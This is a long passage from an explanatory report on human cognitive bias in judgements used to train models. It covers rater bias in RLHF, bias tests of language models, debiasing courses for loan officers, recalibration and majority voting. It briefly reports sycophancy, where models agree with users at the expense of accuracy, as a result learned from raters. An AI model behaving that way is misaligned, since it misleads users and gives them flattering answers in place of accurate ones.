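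In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Suppose the original model gives the long answer half the time. The best balance between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of a long answer by e raised to the power of the reward gap between the long and short answers divided by the penalty's strength. With a strength of 1, the model gives the long answer 60% of the time, as the raters would. With a strength of 0.1, it does so 98% of the time. The developer's choice of penalty strength therefore determines how much the raters' bias grows.

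Real preference data tend to favour longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews the evidence, including work by Singhal and colleagues, who found longer answers over-represented among the preferred ones, and by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight bias towards length. The bias is hard to remove because longer answers are sometimes better. The paper reports that two methods of correcting for length made reward models less accurate at predicting preferences, and more than doubled their failures on requests where people had favoured the longer answer.

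Raters also have biases that are harder to count than length bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, describes raters who prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one, and raters whose standards drift over time. A preference for fluent answers could teach a model to sound surer than it should. The model's overconfidence would then come from the raters' taste rather than from their own forecasts. Confirmation bias can enter in a similar way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tend to prefer answers that match a user's views, which contributes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy.

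#### Do the raters have a preference at all?

Some of the comparisons may not record a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets in which people rated AI answers or the harmfulness of requests on a 100-point scale, looking for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical material more than once. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. One rater scored the reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a similar request in different words.

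Less consistent raters also judged requests to be less harmful, by 13 points on average, so these inconsistencies are not pure noise that a large enough sample would average out. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The consistent raters aren't necessarily right, because somebody who gives almost everything a score near 100 will look consistent whether or not they are thinking. This might explain part of the link between consistency and higher harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

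Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters' state while they work could be another source of shared error. Raters who spend their days reading distressing material might come to favour warmer, more immediately reassuring answers. If many raters work under the same conditions, their judgements would shift together, and checking whether they agree with one another would not reveal the shift. The researchers propose a plan for testing this hypothesis but present no data of their own.

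#### Proposed corrections

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving less weight to comparisons that look biased. The method multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number between 0 and 1. A second language model estimates the likelihood that a cognitive bias led the rater to the chosen answer, and the number falls as that likelihood rises. A comparison counts in full when the number is 1. When the number is near 0, the formula predicts a choice close to 50–50 whatever the rewards are, so the reward model learns almost nothing from the comparison.

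The researchers tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 cognitive biases, with preferences that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A small language model chose the right answer 42.4% of the time before training, 67.6% after training with the correction, and about 2% after the same training without it.

The experiment's design partly explains the size of that improvement. The researchers simulated the raters' bias by reversing preferences, and each comparison set a clearly biased answer against a clearly correct one, whereas real raters' errors will often be harder to spot. The improvement also depended on how well the second model recognised the bias. When it picked out the biased answer more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with uncorrected training, but when it did little better than guessing, accuracy hardly changed.

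*BA-DPO* (2026) estimates how much each rater favours a particular attribute, such as length, and separates that preference from the quality of the answer, much like adjusting for a severe or lenient loan officer. The developer has to name the attribute in advance. In the paper's experiments, correcting for length left the raters' bias towards a second attribute in place, so fixing a well-known bias doesn't guarantee that the others are gone.

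### Testing language models for cognitive bias

Language models learn from human writing and human ratings, so they may make the same mistakes people do. Researchers test this with pairs of questions that differ only in a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, like matched loan applications. The results depend heavily on the model and the test, and they quickly become outdated.

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest surveys, tested 45 models on eight biases, including availability and confirmation bias. The models gave the biased answer between 17.8% and 57.3% of the time. More detailed questions reduced most of the biases, availability in particular. Those models are now old, and some of the questions have debatable answers. One example treats choosing a certain 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average as bias, though a sensible person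 might make that choice.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer made the errors that earlier studies had found on classic puzzles. This may reflect better reasoning, but the puzzles and their solutions are widely available online, so some of the improvement may come from models having seen them before.

Results from new scenarios are more mixed. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models on 30 invented management decisions and found that longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. Anchoring, the pull of a recently seen number on a later estimate, was the only bias that ran in the same direction as in people. The models showed no availability bias and tended to lean the opposite way from people on confirmation bias. Telling a model to restate the numbers before answering reduced anchoring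 in all five relevant scenarios, though five are too few to be sure. The test of longer reasoning was also limited, since one model used about 117 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning whether the researcher allowed it 1,024 or 8,192.

Warning a model about bias can make some of its answers less accurate. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found that three older models chose the first option in a list about 78% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. Instructions designed to counter bias greatly reduced this tendency, but made the models slightly less accurate on questions about judgement, such as those involving anchoring.

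#### Confirmation bias in models that search

A lender is more likely to use a language model to investigate an application than to answer puzzles. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten recent models on this kind of investigative work. Each model answered questions by searching a small collection of documents about invented people and events and choosing which ones to open. In some trials, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The documents were the same with or without the suggestion, so any drop in accuracy came from the suggestion.

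| Model | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | Drop in how often searches found evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | 55.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 points | 41.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 points | 0 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | No detected loss | No detected drop |

In the two GPT models, the bias arose during the search, which turned up much less evidence against the suggestion. Haiku found that evidence as often as before but still gave more wrong answers, so its problem arose after the search. Instructing the models to look for opposing evidence did not reliably help, and in some cases a model opened more of it and became less accurate. Confirmation bias can enter during the search or afterwards, in language models as in people, and a fix for one stage doesn't necessarily help with the other.

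#### Models don't err just as people do

Taken together, models' answers to bias tests still differ from people's. In *Just Be Human*, Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026) put 11 standard questions to 914 people and 12 language models, including GPT-6 Astra, and trained a simple program to tell them apart. When the program compared the answers of a random person and a random model, it rated the model as more likely to be a model about 99% of the time, even when that model was not in its training data. Answers to three questions were enough to tell people and models apart.

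The result means that officers' measured biases are a poor guide to what a language model will do with the same files. It doesn't mean that models are less biased. Some of the questions have correct answers, such as how many committees of two a group of ten can form (45), and a program could identify a model because it gets them right. A lender can test the model by giving it old applications whose outcomes are known, once without comment and once with an officer's remark that the applicant is probably lying. The lender should then compare both the documents the model opens and the conclusions it reaches.

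## Training people before their judgements are used

A lender that trains its loan officers may get better decisions on current applications and better labels for training a model. One gain can come without the other. If a course makes each officer more consistent but doesn't correct the errors they all share, a model trained on their decisions will reproduce those errors.

Telling officers about overconfidence and confirmation bias is the cheapest kind of training and probably the least useful. In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reviewed early attempts at debiasing and distinguished four methods: warning people about a bias, explaining which way it pushes their judgement, giving them feedback on their own answers, and coaching them at length. He found that warnings achieved little. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, reviewed later research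 and still ranked instruction without practice as the least effective approach. After a lecture on bias, an officer still has to notice when it affects her own work, and most people believe they are less biased than others (the bias blind spot). She also has to know how far to correct herself, which she can't learn from a general warning.

### Techniques that officers can practise

#### Considering the opposite

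The students in the capital punishment experiment judged a study more favourably when it agreed with them. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the experiment with new instructions. They asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which didn't help. They asked others to consider at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and this largely removed the bias.

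An officer could apply the idea to a loan file like this:

1. Write down a provisional decision and the chance of repayment.
2. Pick the fact that counted most, and ask whether it would have seemed as convincing if it had pointed the other way.
3. Write down the two strongest reasons why the decision might be wrong.
4. Open or request a document that could show whether one of those reasons is right.
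5. Decide again, and keep both answers on file.

Asking people for two reasons is probably better than asking for ten, because struggling to find more can backfire, as it did for the people who had to recall twelve times they had been assertive. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the real outcome had been predictable.

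*Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* reviewed 87 studies of debiasing in health, many of which used this or a similar technique. It counted 60 interventions as at least partly successful, which is encouraging, but the count doesn't show how large the effects were.

#### The premortem

In a premortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, the leader describes a plan and asks everyone to suppose that it has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down why. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, and the group changes the plan to deal with the most serious ones. The exercise makes it acceptable to voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal. It is too slow for ordinary loan applications but would suit a very large loan or the decision whether to automate lending.

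The evidence for premortems is thin. Klein wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it, citing a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. That study used invented events, so the researchers couldn't check whether anyone's reasons were right. In a 2010 experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than an ordinary critique did, which is an improvement only if they were overconfident. Imagining a default in detail could also make it seem more likely, because people tend to judge events they can easily picture as more probable. Loan officers should therefore use a premortem to find risks, but estimate the size of those risks from the lender's records.

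#### Calibration practice

Practice with prompt feedback may explain why weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain, but it doesn't seem to make them well calibrated in general. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) cites research in which forecasters were overconfident about general knowledge questions.

In 1980 Sarah Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others, so loan officers should practise on loans rather than trivia.

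A lender can train its loan officers on old loans with known outcomes, so they don't have to wait years to find out whether each loan is repaid. It can draw 200 of these loans at random, hide the outcomes, and ask each officer to estimate the chance that each loan was repaid. The officer then sees a table comparing her forecasts with the outcomes, which might show that 80% of the loans she rated at 95% were repaid, and tries another 200. The sample should not include loans she handled herself. It also can't include applications the lender turned down, because they have no repayment outcome, so the practice doesn't teach her whether she denies too many people.

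#### Statistical rules

Richard Nisbett and colleagues showed in the 1980s that people can learn statistical rules and apply them outside the classroom. Graduate students in psychology and medicine, who deal with a lot of uncertain evidence, got better at reasoning about everyday problems. Shorter lessons can also work, but their effects fade. In 1991 Fong and Nisbett taught people that large samples are more reliable than small ones, using examples from either sport or ability testing. Immediately after the lesson, people applied the rule equally well to both subjects. Two weeks later they did worse on the subject they hadn't studied, though still better than untrained people.

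The most useful rule for a loan officer is to start from the base rate. Suppose 8% of restaurant loans default, and a missed rent payment appears in the files of 40% of restaurants that default and 20% of those that repay. The missed payment is twice as common among defaulters, so it doubles the odds of default:

odds of default = (8 / 92) × (40 / 20) = 16 / 92, or a chance of about 15%

A loan officer who relies on memorable cases might estimate 40%. The calculation corrects availability bias more directly than a warning would, because it has her start from a count of all the loans instead of the ones she remembers.

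### How much training helps

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of debiasing courses for students, with 10,941 participants. Across the 41 studies that the researchers could pool, training reduced biased answers by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained students, where 50% would mean no effect. The researchers rated every trial's risk of distorted results as high or unclear, and they suspect that some disappointing trials went unpublished, so the true effect may be smaller. *Change my mind*, a University of Queensland press release (2025) about the review, overstates the effect by describing erroneous thinking as reversible.

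*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, written by members of the review team, reports that games worked better than lectures and that courses on several biases worked better than courses on one. Overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, but confirmation bias hardly changed.

Morewedge and colleagues got better results on confirmation bias with a detective game. Players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions that tend to bring out the bias. After each level, they see how biased their decisions were and practise on new problems. The researchers randomly assigned 243 people to play the game for about an hour or watch a half-hour video about the same biases. They tested everyone before and after, and retested 196 of them eight weeks later.

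| | Reduction in confirmation bias straight after | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Video | 0.38 | 0.26 |

These effect sizes measure how much the same people changed, so they aren't comparable with the review's 0.26, which compares trained with untrained people. The experiment had no untrained group, and some of the change may come from taking a similar test twice. Repeating the test can't explain why the game worked better than the video, though. Straight after training, people who had watched the video were better at recognising biases than people who had played the game (scoring 69 out of 100, against 59), yet they committed them more often.

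Neither this experiment nor a second one, which covered three other biases, included training on overconfidence or availability. A lender can't assume that a course with good results on confirmation bias will also help with either of these.

### Whether the gains last and reach real work

People often learn to solve a type of problem in a lesson but then fail to recognise it at work. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 adequate studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, and only one that tested whether the training carried over to a different setting.

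That exception, probably the best-known field test, was *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019). Business students in Paris played the detective game in sessions spread over 20 days. In an ordinary class, they also solved a case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing it was connected to the game. In the case, each student led a racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day. Racing looks like the better choice at first, and students can see that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold only if they compare two charts.

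Of the 108 students who hadn't yet trained, 72.2% made the mistake of choosing to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. Trained students were therefore 19% less likely to make the mistake. The abstract on the journal's website also gives 19%, but a copy of the full article gives 29%. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing but not reliably more against it. The result is good evidence that training can carry over to a new kind of problem, but most of the trained students still got the answer wrong.

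Students chose when to train, so the more careful ones may have signed up earlier. To address this, Sellier and colleagues looked at the 50 students who trained within a day before or after the case. The gap was larger in this group, at 50.0% against 85.7%, though 50 students are too few for a precise estimate.

The gains may also fade. Among students who had trained 11 days or less before the case, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had trained about six or seven weeks before it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the group with the longer gap had only 57 students, so a substantial decline is also possible. In Morewedge and colleagues' experiment, the game's effect on confirmation bias roughly halved in eight weeks. A refresher every few months seems sensible, though these studies didn't test one.

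Training can also reduce bias on types of problem it didn't cover. The game had taught three of the six types of confirmation bias problem that Morewedge and colleagues tested, and people improved on the other three as well. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, by Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), extends the research to professionals. In the study, 56 people who assess national risks for a European government and 116 students took a 40-minute training session. Both groups became less biased, on questions about floods and terrorism as well as general ones. But the test came straight after the training, there was no untrained group for comparison, and the analysts still gave biased answers to at least 35% of the questions.

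#### Correcting too far

In the racing case the right answer is to withdraw, so a course that only made students timid would appear to work. Sellier and colleagues checked whether lower confidence explained their result and found that it didn't. A better check would be a second case in which racing is the right decision.

A lender can easily cause the same problem when it trains officers to be less overconfident. In the example of the 1,000 loans, officers forecast repayment rates of 60%, 80% and 95% for three groups, and the actual rates were 60%, 70% and 80%. If a course leads officers to take 10 points off every forecast, the reliability term of their Brier score improves from 0.01425 to 0.00325, although their 60% forecasts, which were right, are now too low. If they take off 25 points, the term rises to 0.02425, worse than before the course. Feedback on each officer's own forecasts reduces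 this risk, because she can see where she is overconfident and where she isn't.

### What an hour of training did for forecasters

The strongest evidence on real predictions comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team in forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test, and the project randomly assigned them either a training module lasting less than an hour or no training. The module taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates, update when new evidence arrived and watch for common biases. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported results from the first two years in 2014, and Chang and colleagues later covered all four years.

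Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than untrained forecasters' in successive years. Nobody knew the answers when the forecasters made their predictions, so the test was very unlikely to have repeated the training material. The trained group was still ahead at the end of each tournament year, several months after it began. Experience alone didn't have this effect, since people who returned for another year without training were no more accurate than newcomers.

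The result is less certain for a lender for two reasons. The analysis excluded anyone who forecast on 30 or fewer questions, so it covers only people who stayed motivated. And in two of the four years, part of the gain seems to have come from trained forecasters revising their predictions more often. A loan officer usually decides once, so she may not get that part of the gain.

Trained forecasters did best on the predictions they explained with a base rate. This fits the advice to start with a base rate, though they may have used base rates mainly on easier questions.

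#### Did training reduce bias or noise?

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model, BIN, developed to find out why the forecasters improved. The paper explains the model's three components with an example in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster estimates the chance of two heads.

| The forecaster | Her forecast | Average Brier score |
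|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the tosses | Always 25% | 0.1875 |
| Learns the first toss (information) | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.125 |
| Wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time (bias) | Always 36% | 0.1996 |
| Hears about an unrelated toss and takes it for the first (noise) | 50% or 0%, regardless of the real toss | 0.25 |

Information and noise both make forecasts vary, but only the variation from information follows what really happens.

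For real events, researchers can't see what each forecaster knows. The model therefore assumes a hidden quantity, *Z\**, which combines all the evidence for and against an event, and the event happens if *Z\** is above zero. Another quantity, *Z*, represents how a forecaster reads the evidence:

bias = average of *Z* − average of *Z\**

information = covariance of *Z* and *Z\**

noise = variance of *Z* − covariance of *Z* and *Z\**

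Covariance measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Satopää and colleagues estimated the components for trained and untrained forecasters from their predictions on many questions. They then changed one component at a time to calculate how much each contributed to the difference in Brier scores between the two groups. Each component's contribution depends on the order of the changes, so they averaged it over all six possible orders.

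Thirty days before the outcomes were known, estimated bias was almost the same for untrained individuals (0.46) and trained ones (0.45). The researchers concluded that the training, which was meant to reduce bias, had worked mainly by reducing noise.

"Bias" here means only a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate the chance that the status quo would change, and both groups overestimated it. If one forecaster's confirmation bias pushes her estimates up and another's pushes his down, the model counts much of the effect as noise. Because noise can look like overconfidence, less noise may partly explain why Mellers and colleagues found trained forecasters less overconfident. The result therefore means that training did little about an error most forecasters shared, though it may still have affected their cognitive biases.

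In the example of the five officers who overrated a 10% risk, squared bias made up 36 of their mean squared error of 44, and noise made up the other 8. If training halves the noise, a typical officer's error falls to 40 and applicants get more consistent decisions. But a model trained on thousands of such judgements would improve very little, because it already averages out most of the noise. Training would help more with a small gold standard, which has few judgements to average. It could also help where noisy labels make a model amplify a bias, as they did in the experiment with sad and happy faces.

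Teamwork may do more to reduce shared bias. Trained forecasters who debated their predictions in teams had an estimated bias of 0.31, compared with 0.42 for those who worked alone. A lender that tries this should have officers write down their own figures before the discussion, so that it still has independent judgements.

### Training against prejudice

Courses meant to reduce prejudice against social groups have a weaker record. In 2016 Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine short exercises that reduced people's automatic racial preferences on a reaction-time test. None of the effects lasted more than a few days. Patrick Forscher and colleagues reviewed 492 studies in 2019 and found little evidence that changing people's scores on such tests changes how they behave. If officers hold women to a higher standard, the lender shouldn't treat a course as the solution until approval decisions have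 changed, even if officers are enthusiastic about it or give better answers on a questionnaire afterwards.

### Testing a course before relying on it

A lender can run a fair trial by training half of its officers now and the rest later:

1. Ask all the officers to judge the same old applications, including some from the gold standard, and record their decisions and probabilities.
2. Choose at random who takes the course first.
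3. Two or three months later, give both groups new applications as part of their normal work, without mentioning the course. Someone who didn't design the course should choose the applications, and the officer's first impression should be right in some of them and wrong in others.
4. Compare how much each group changed. Calculate average error and scatter separately, and check whether trained officers have started denying good applicants.
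5. Train one model on each group's new judgements and test both against the gold standard, to see whether the labels have improved.

Training the second group later gives the lender a comparison while still letting everyone take the course. Without that comparison, the lender couldn't separate the effect of training from the effect of taking the test a second time or of a change in the economy.

Few lenders have enough officers to detect a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.26 that Swaryandini and colleagues found, a trial that tests officers only after the course needs about 230 people in each group. If the lender also tests them beforehand, it can allow for how good each officer already was. About 85 in each group are then enough, provided scores before and after have a correlation of 0.8. Even then, a lender with 20 in each group could reliably detect only an effect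 of about 0.5 or more, so a disappointing result wouldn't prove that the course was useless.

Whatever the result, for every decision it may later use as a label, the lender should record whether the officer had taken the course, and when. Otherwise it can't separate judgements made before training from those made after.

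## Correcting judgements and labels with data before a model learns from them

Training its officers doesn't fix the lender's years of older judgements, and new judgements will still contain any errors the training didn't remove. The lender can correct many of these errors with arithmetic, because past forecasts and their outcomes show which way officers tend to err and by how much. But every correction rests on an assumption, and if the assumption is wrong, the correction adds a new error. The lender should keep the original judgement next to each corrected one so that it can undo bad corrections.

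| Repair | Error it fixes | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a base rate | Forecasts built only on the details of one case | A rate taken from the wrong group of cases |
| Recalibrate probabilities | Overconfidence, or general optimism or pessimism | A rule that fits old cases but not new ones |
| Combine several judges | Noise | More mistakes, if most judges are wrong about the same cases |
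| Look for suspect labels | Scattered wrong labels | Removal of labels that are unusual but correct |
| Hide irrelevant facts | Reactions to a name, or to a colleague's opinion | Loss of facts that mattered |
| Change the target | Labels that measure the wrong thing | Outcomes that are late, missing or biased in a new way |

### Starting from the base rate

In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells Daniel Kahneman's story about a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members, including Kahneman, privately estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. About 40% had given up, and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The expert had known this when making the first estimate but hadn't used it. The team finished after eight years,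 and schools rarely used the curriculum.

Kahneman and Tversky had proposed a remedy in 1979, which later became known as reference-class forecasting. Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, describes it in three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Find out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
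3. Use that distribution to forecast the new project, instead of trying to predict the particular events that will affect it.

Flyvbjerg found that rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more, and that cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. He argues that errors caused by poor data or crude methods would average about zero and shrink as methods improved. He instead blames optimism and planners who deliberately understate costs to win funding.

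For the UK transport department, he and the consultancy Cowi turned such records into percentages for planners to add to their estimates. For a road, adding 15% gave an even chance of staying within budget, and adding 32% gave an 80% chance. For rail, the figures were 40% and 57%. In 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail figures to a proposed Edinburgh tram line, for which the promoter had budgeted about £320 million. Based on past projects, the line needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

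Evidence for the method is mostly favourable but mixed. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 studies. In one, the method improved cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey. In another, it offered no clear benefit to Iceland's road authority, whose forecasts were already fairly accurate. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some worthwhile ones, with no overall economic gain. Some researchers also attribute overruns mainly to complexity and honest error rather than bias. This dispute matters more for explaining overruns than for correcting forecasts, because an average past error is worth correcting whatever its cause, as long as that cause persists.

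People can also game the correction. Cantarelli and colleagues cite warnings that sponsors who expect an uplift may submit a lower estimate. Similarly, loan officers who know that the lender takes ten points off their forecasts could add ten points before submitting them.

#### Choosing the class

The uplift depends heavily on which past projects count as similar. The British rail figures of 2004 came from 46 projects. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects later enlarged the class to 355 for *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). The uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget fell from 40% to 19%, while that for an 80% chance hardly changed, from 57% to 60%. Only 18 of the 355 projects were British, and for those alone the uplift for a 50% chance was 12%. The consultancy considers fewer than 20 projects too few, so it recommends the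 international class for rail. For road costs it had 202 British projects and recommends using those.

A lender faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose a restaurant that opened last year applies for a loan. Of 1,000 past loans to restaurants, 8% defaulted. Of the 100 that went to restaurants less than two years old, 15% did. Only four went to new restaurants in the applicant's district, and one of those defaulted. The last class is the most similar to the applicant, but with only four loans, the true default rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 70%. With the 100 loans to new restaurants, the range is about 9% to 23%, which is still wide but much narrower, so 15% is a sensible starting point.

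The officer may know something about this restaurant that the class doesn't reflect. Kahneman and Tversky advised moving the forecaster's best guess towards the class average, and past forecasts can show how far. Suppose that whenever officers estimated 10 points above the class rate, actual defaults were only 3 points above it. If the officer estimates 40% for this restaurant, her estimate is 25 points above the class rate of 15%, so the corrected estimate is 15 + 0.3 × 25, or 22.5%.

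In *The Green Book 2026*, its guide to appraising public spending, the UK Treasury asks public bodies to measure their own average forecast errors and adjust new estimates accordingly. Bodies without their own records may use generic figures. A lender's own records are likewise the best place to start, though the default rate on loans it granted is probably too low an estimate for the kind of applicant its officers usually turn down.

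### Recalibrating the officers' probabilities

A base rate corrects a forecast using the outcomes of similar cases, whereas recalibration uses the forecasters' own record. In the example of the 1,000 loans, replacing the officers' forecasts of 60%, 80% and 95% with the actual repayment rates of 60%, 70% and 80% lowers the Brier score from 0.20525 to 0.1910.

This simple replacement needs plenty of loans at every stated probability, and gives no answer when an officer writes down 87%. A formula can fill the gaps. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, used one called the linear-in-log-odds rule:

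logit(corrected probability) = α × logit(stated probability) + β

The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. Software calculates the values of α and β that make the corrected probabilities fit the known outcomes as well as possible.

The first parameter, α, changes how extreme the forecasts are. If α is 0.5 and β is 0, the corrected odds are the square root of the stated odds. A forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 67% (2 to 1), and a forecast of 20% becomes 33%. Both move towards 50%, which corrects for someone who is too sure in both directions. An α above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, which corrects for someone who is too cautious.

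The second parameter, β, moves every forecast in the same direction. If α is 1 and β is −0.69, the odds halve. The 80% forecast again becomes 67%, but the 20% forecast becomes 11%. This correction suits an officer who is too hopeful about everybody.

Fitted to the 1,000 loans, the rule has an α of about 0.38 and a β of about 0.28. It turns forecasts of 60%, 80% and 95% into 61%, 69% and 80%, and 87% into 73%. β is positive, even though the officers were too optimistic, because such a small α would otherwise pull the 60% forecasts, which were right, down to 54%. The lender therefore has to interpret α and β together.

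The score of 0.1910 makes recalibration look better than it is, because the lender chose the corrections after seeing how these same loans turned out. To measure how much recalibration helps, the lender should fit the rule to older loans and score the corrected forecasts on newer ones. A rule fitted to one officer's 50 loans may well do worse than no correction. A rule fitted before an officer takes a course on overconfidence will overcorrect if the course makes the officer less overconfident.

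Recalibration doesn't change the order in which officers rank applicants, as long as α is positive and the lender applies the same rule to every forecast. It can also miss a bias against a group. If officers underrate women and overrate men by similar amounts, their forecasts may look well calibrated overall, and the fitted rule will change almost nothing. The lender has to draw a separate calibration curve for each group to see the problem.

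### When a majority vote makes things worse

Several judgements of one case are usually better than one, because averaging reduces noise. But a vote can also turn a common mistake into a nearly certain one. Suppose three judges answer yes or no independently, and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*):

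*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = *p*²(3 − 2*p*)

Subtracting *p* gives *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), the advantage of the majority over a single judge. It is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when *p* is below one half. Adding more judges widens the gap in both cases.

| Chance that each judge is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of seven is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 97% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% |
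| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% |

Someone can be right about most cases and still be wrong about most of the cases that matter. If 1% of applications are fraudulent, an officer who clears every application is right 99% of the time but never catches a fraud. Few people are that extreme, but people do tend to say "no" more readily when the thing they are looking for is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

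Epping and colleagues showed the problem with data from an earlier experiment, in which students looked at pictures of white blood cells and picked out the cancerous ones, called "blasts". When 10% of the cells were blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. When 25% were blasts, individuals missed a smaller share and voting helped.

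The formula also assumes that the judges err independently. Officers who work in the same office, use the same manual and remember the same fraud from last year probably make some of the same mistakes, so extra votes will help less than the table suggests, even when most officers are right.

### An experiment on labelling rare cases

Epping and colleagues then tested several repairs on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app. The 290 annotators looked at the same kind of blood cells. A third of the images were gold-standard cases, for which the app showed the right answer after each response and ranked the annotators. The other two-thirds represented the images a client would want labelled, and annotators got no feedback on them.

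Blasts always made up 20% of the images without feedback, but either 20% or 50% of the gold-standard images. Annotators gave either a yes-or-no answer or a probability, set with a slider, that the cell was a blast. The slider's scoring rewarded honest probabilities. Combining these two variations gave four groups of 67 to 75 people.

Balanced feedback, with blasts making up 50% of the gold-standard images, made annotators more willing to answer "blast". They missed fewer blasts among the other images but raised more false alarms, and this happened with both kinds of answer. An organisation can therefore change how its annotators judge real cases by changing only the gold-standard cases mixed in with them.

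The researchers also recalibrated the probabilities with the linear-in-log-odds rule, in two stages. First they fitted a separate rule to each annotator's answers on the gold-standard images. They then averaged nine people's corrected probabilities for each image and fitted another rule to those averages, again using the gold-standard images. A label counted as "blast" if the final probability was above 50%. These are the results for the groups whose feedback contained 20% blasts:

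| Labels | Blasts missed by individuals | Blasts missed by crowds of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 28% |
| Probabilities, uncorrected | 35–40% | Well below 28% |
| Probabilities, each person recalibrated | 58% | About 55% |
| The same, with the crowd's average recalibrated too | – | About 9% |

Recalibrating individual annotators led to many more missed blasts. Epping and colleagues suggest that recalibration is unstable when each person has seen few gold-standard cases. An annotator who completed the minimum of 200 images would have seen only about 13 gold-standard blasts. But good calibration can also increase misses by itself. If a fifth of cells are blasts, a well-calibrated annotator who can't tell blasts from other cells would give every cell a 20% chance of being a blast, and would therefore miss every blast at a 50% cutoff.

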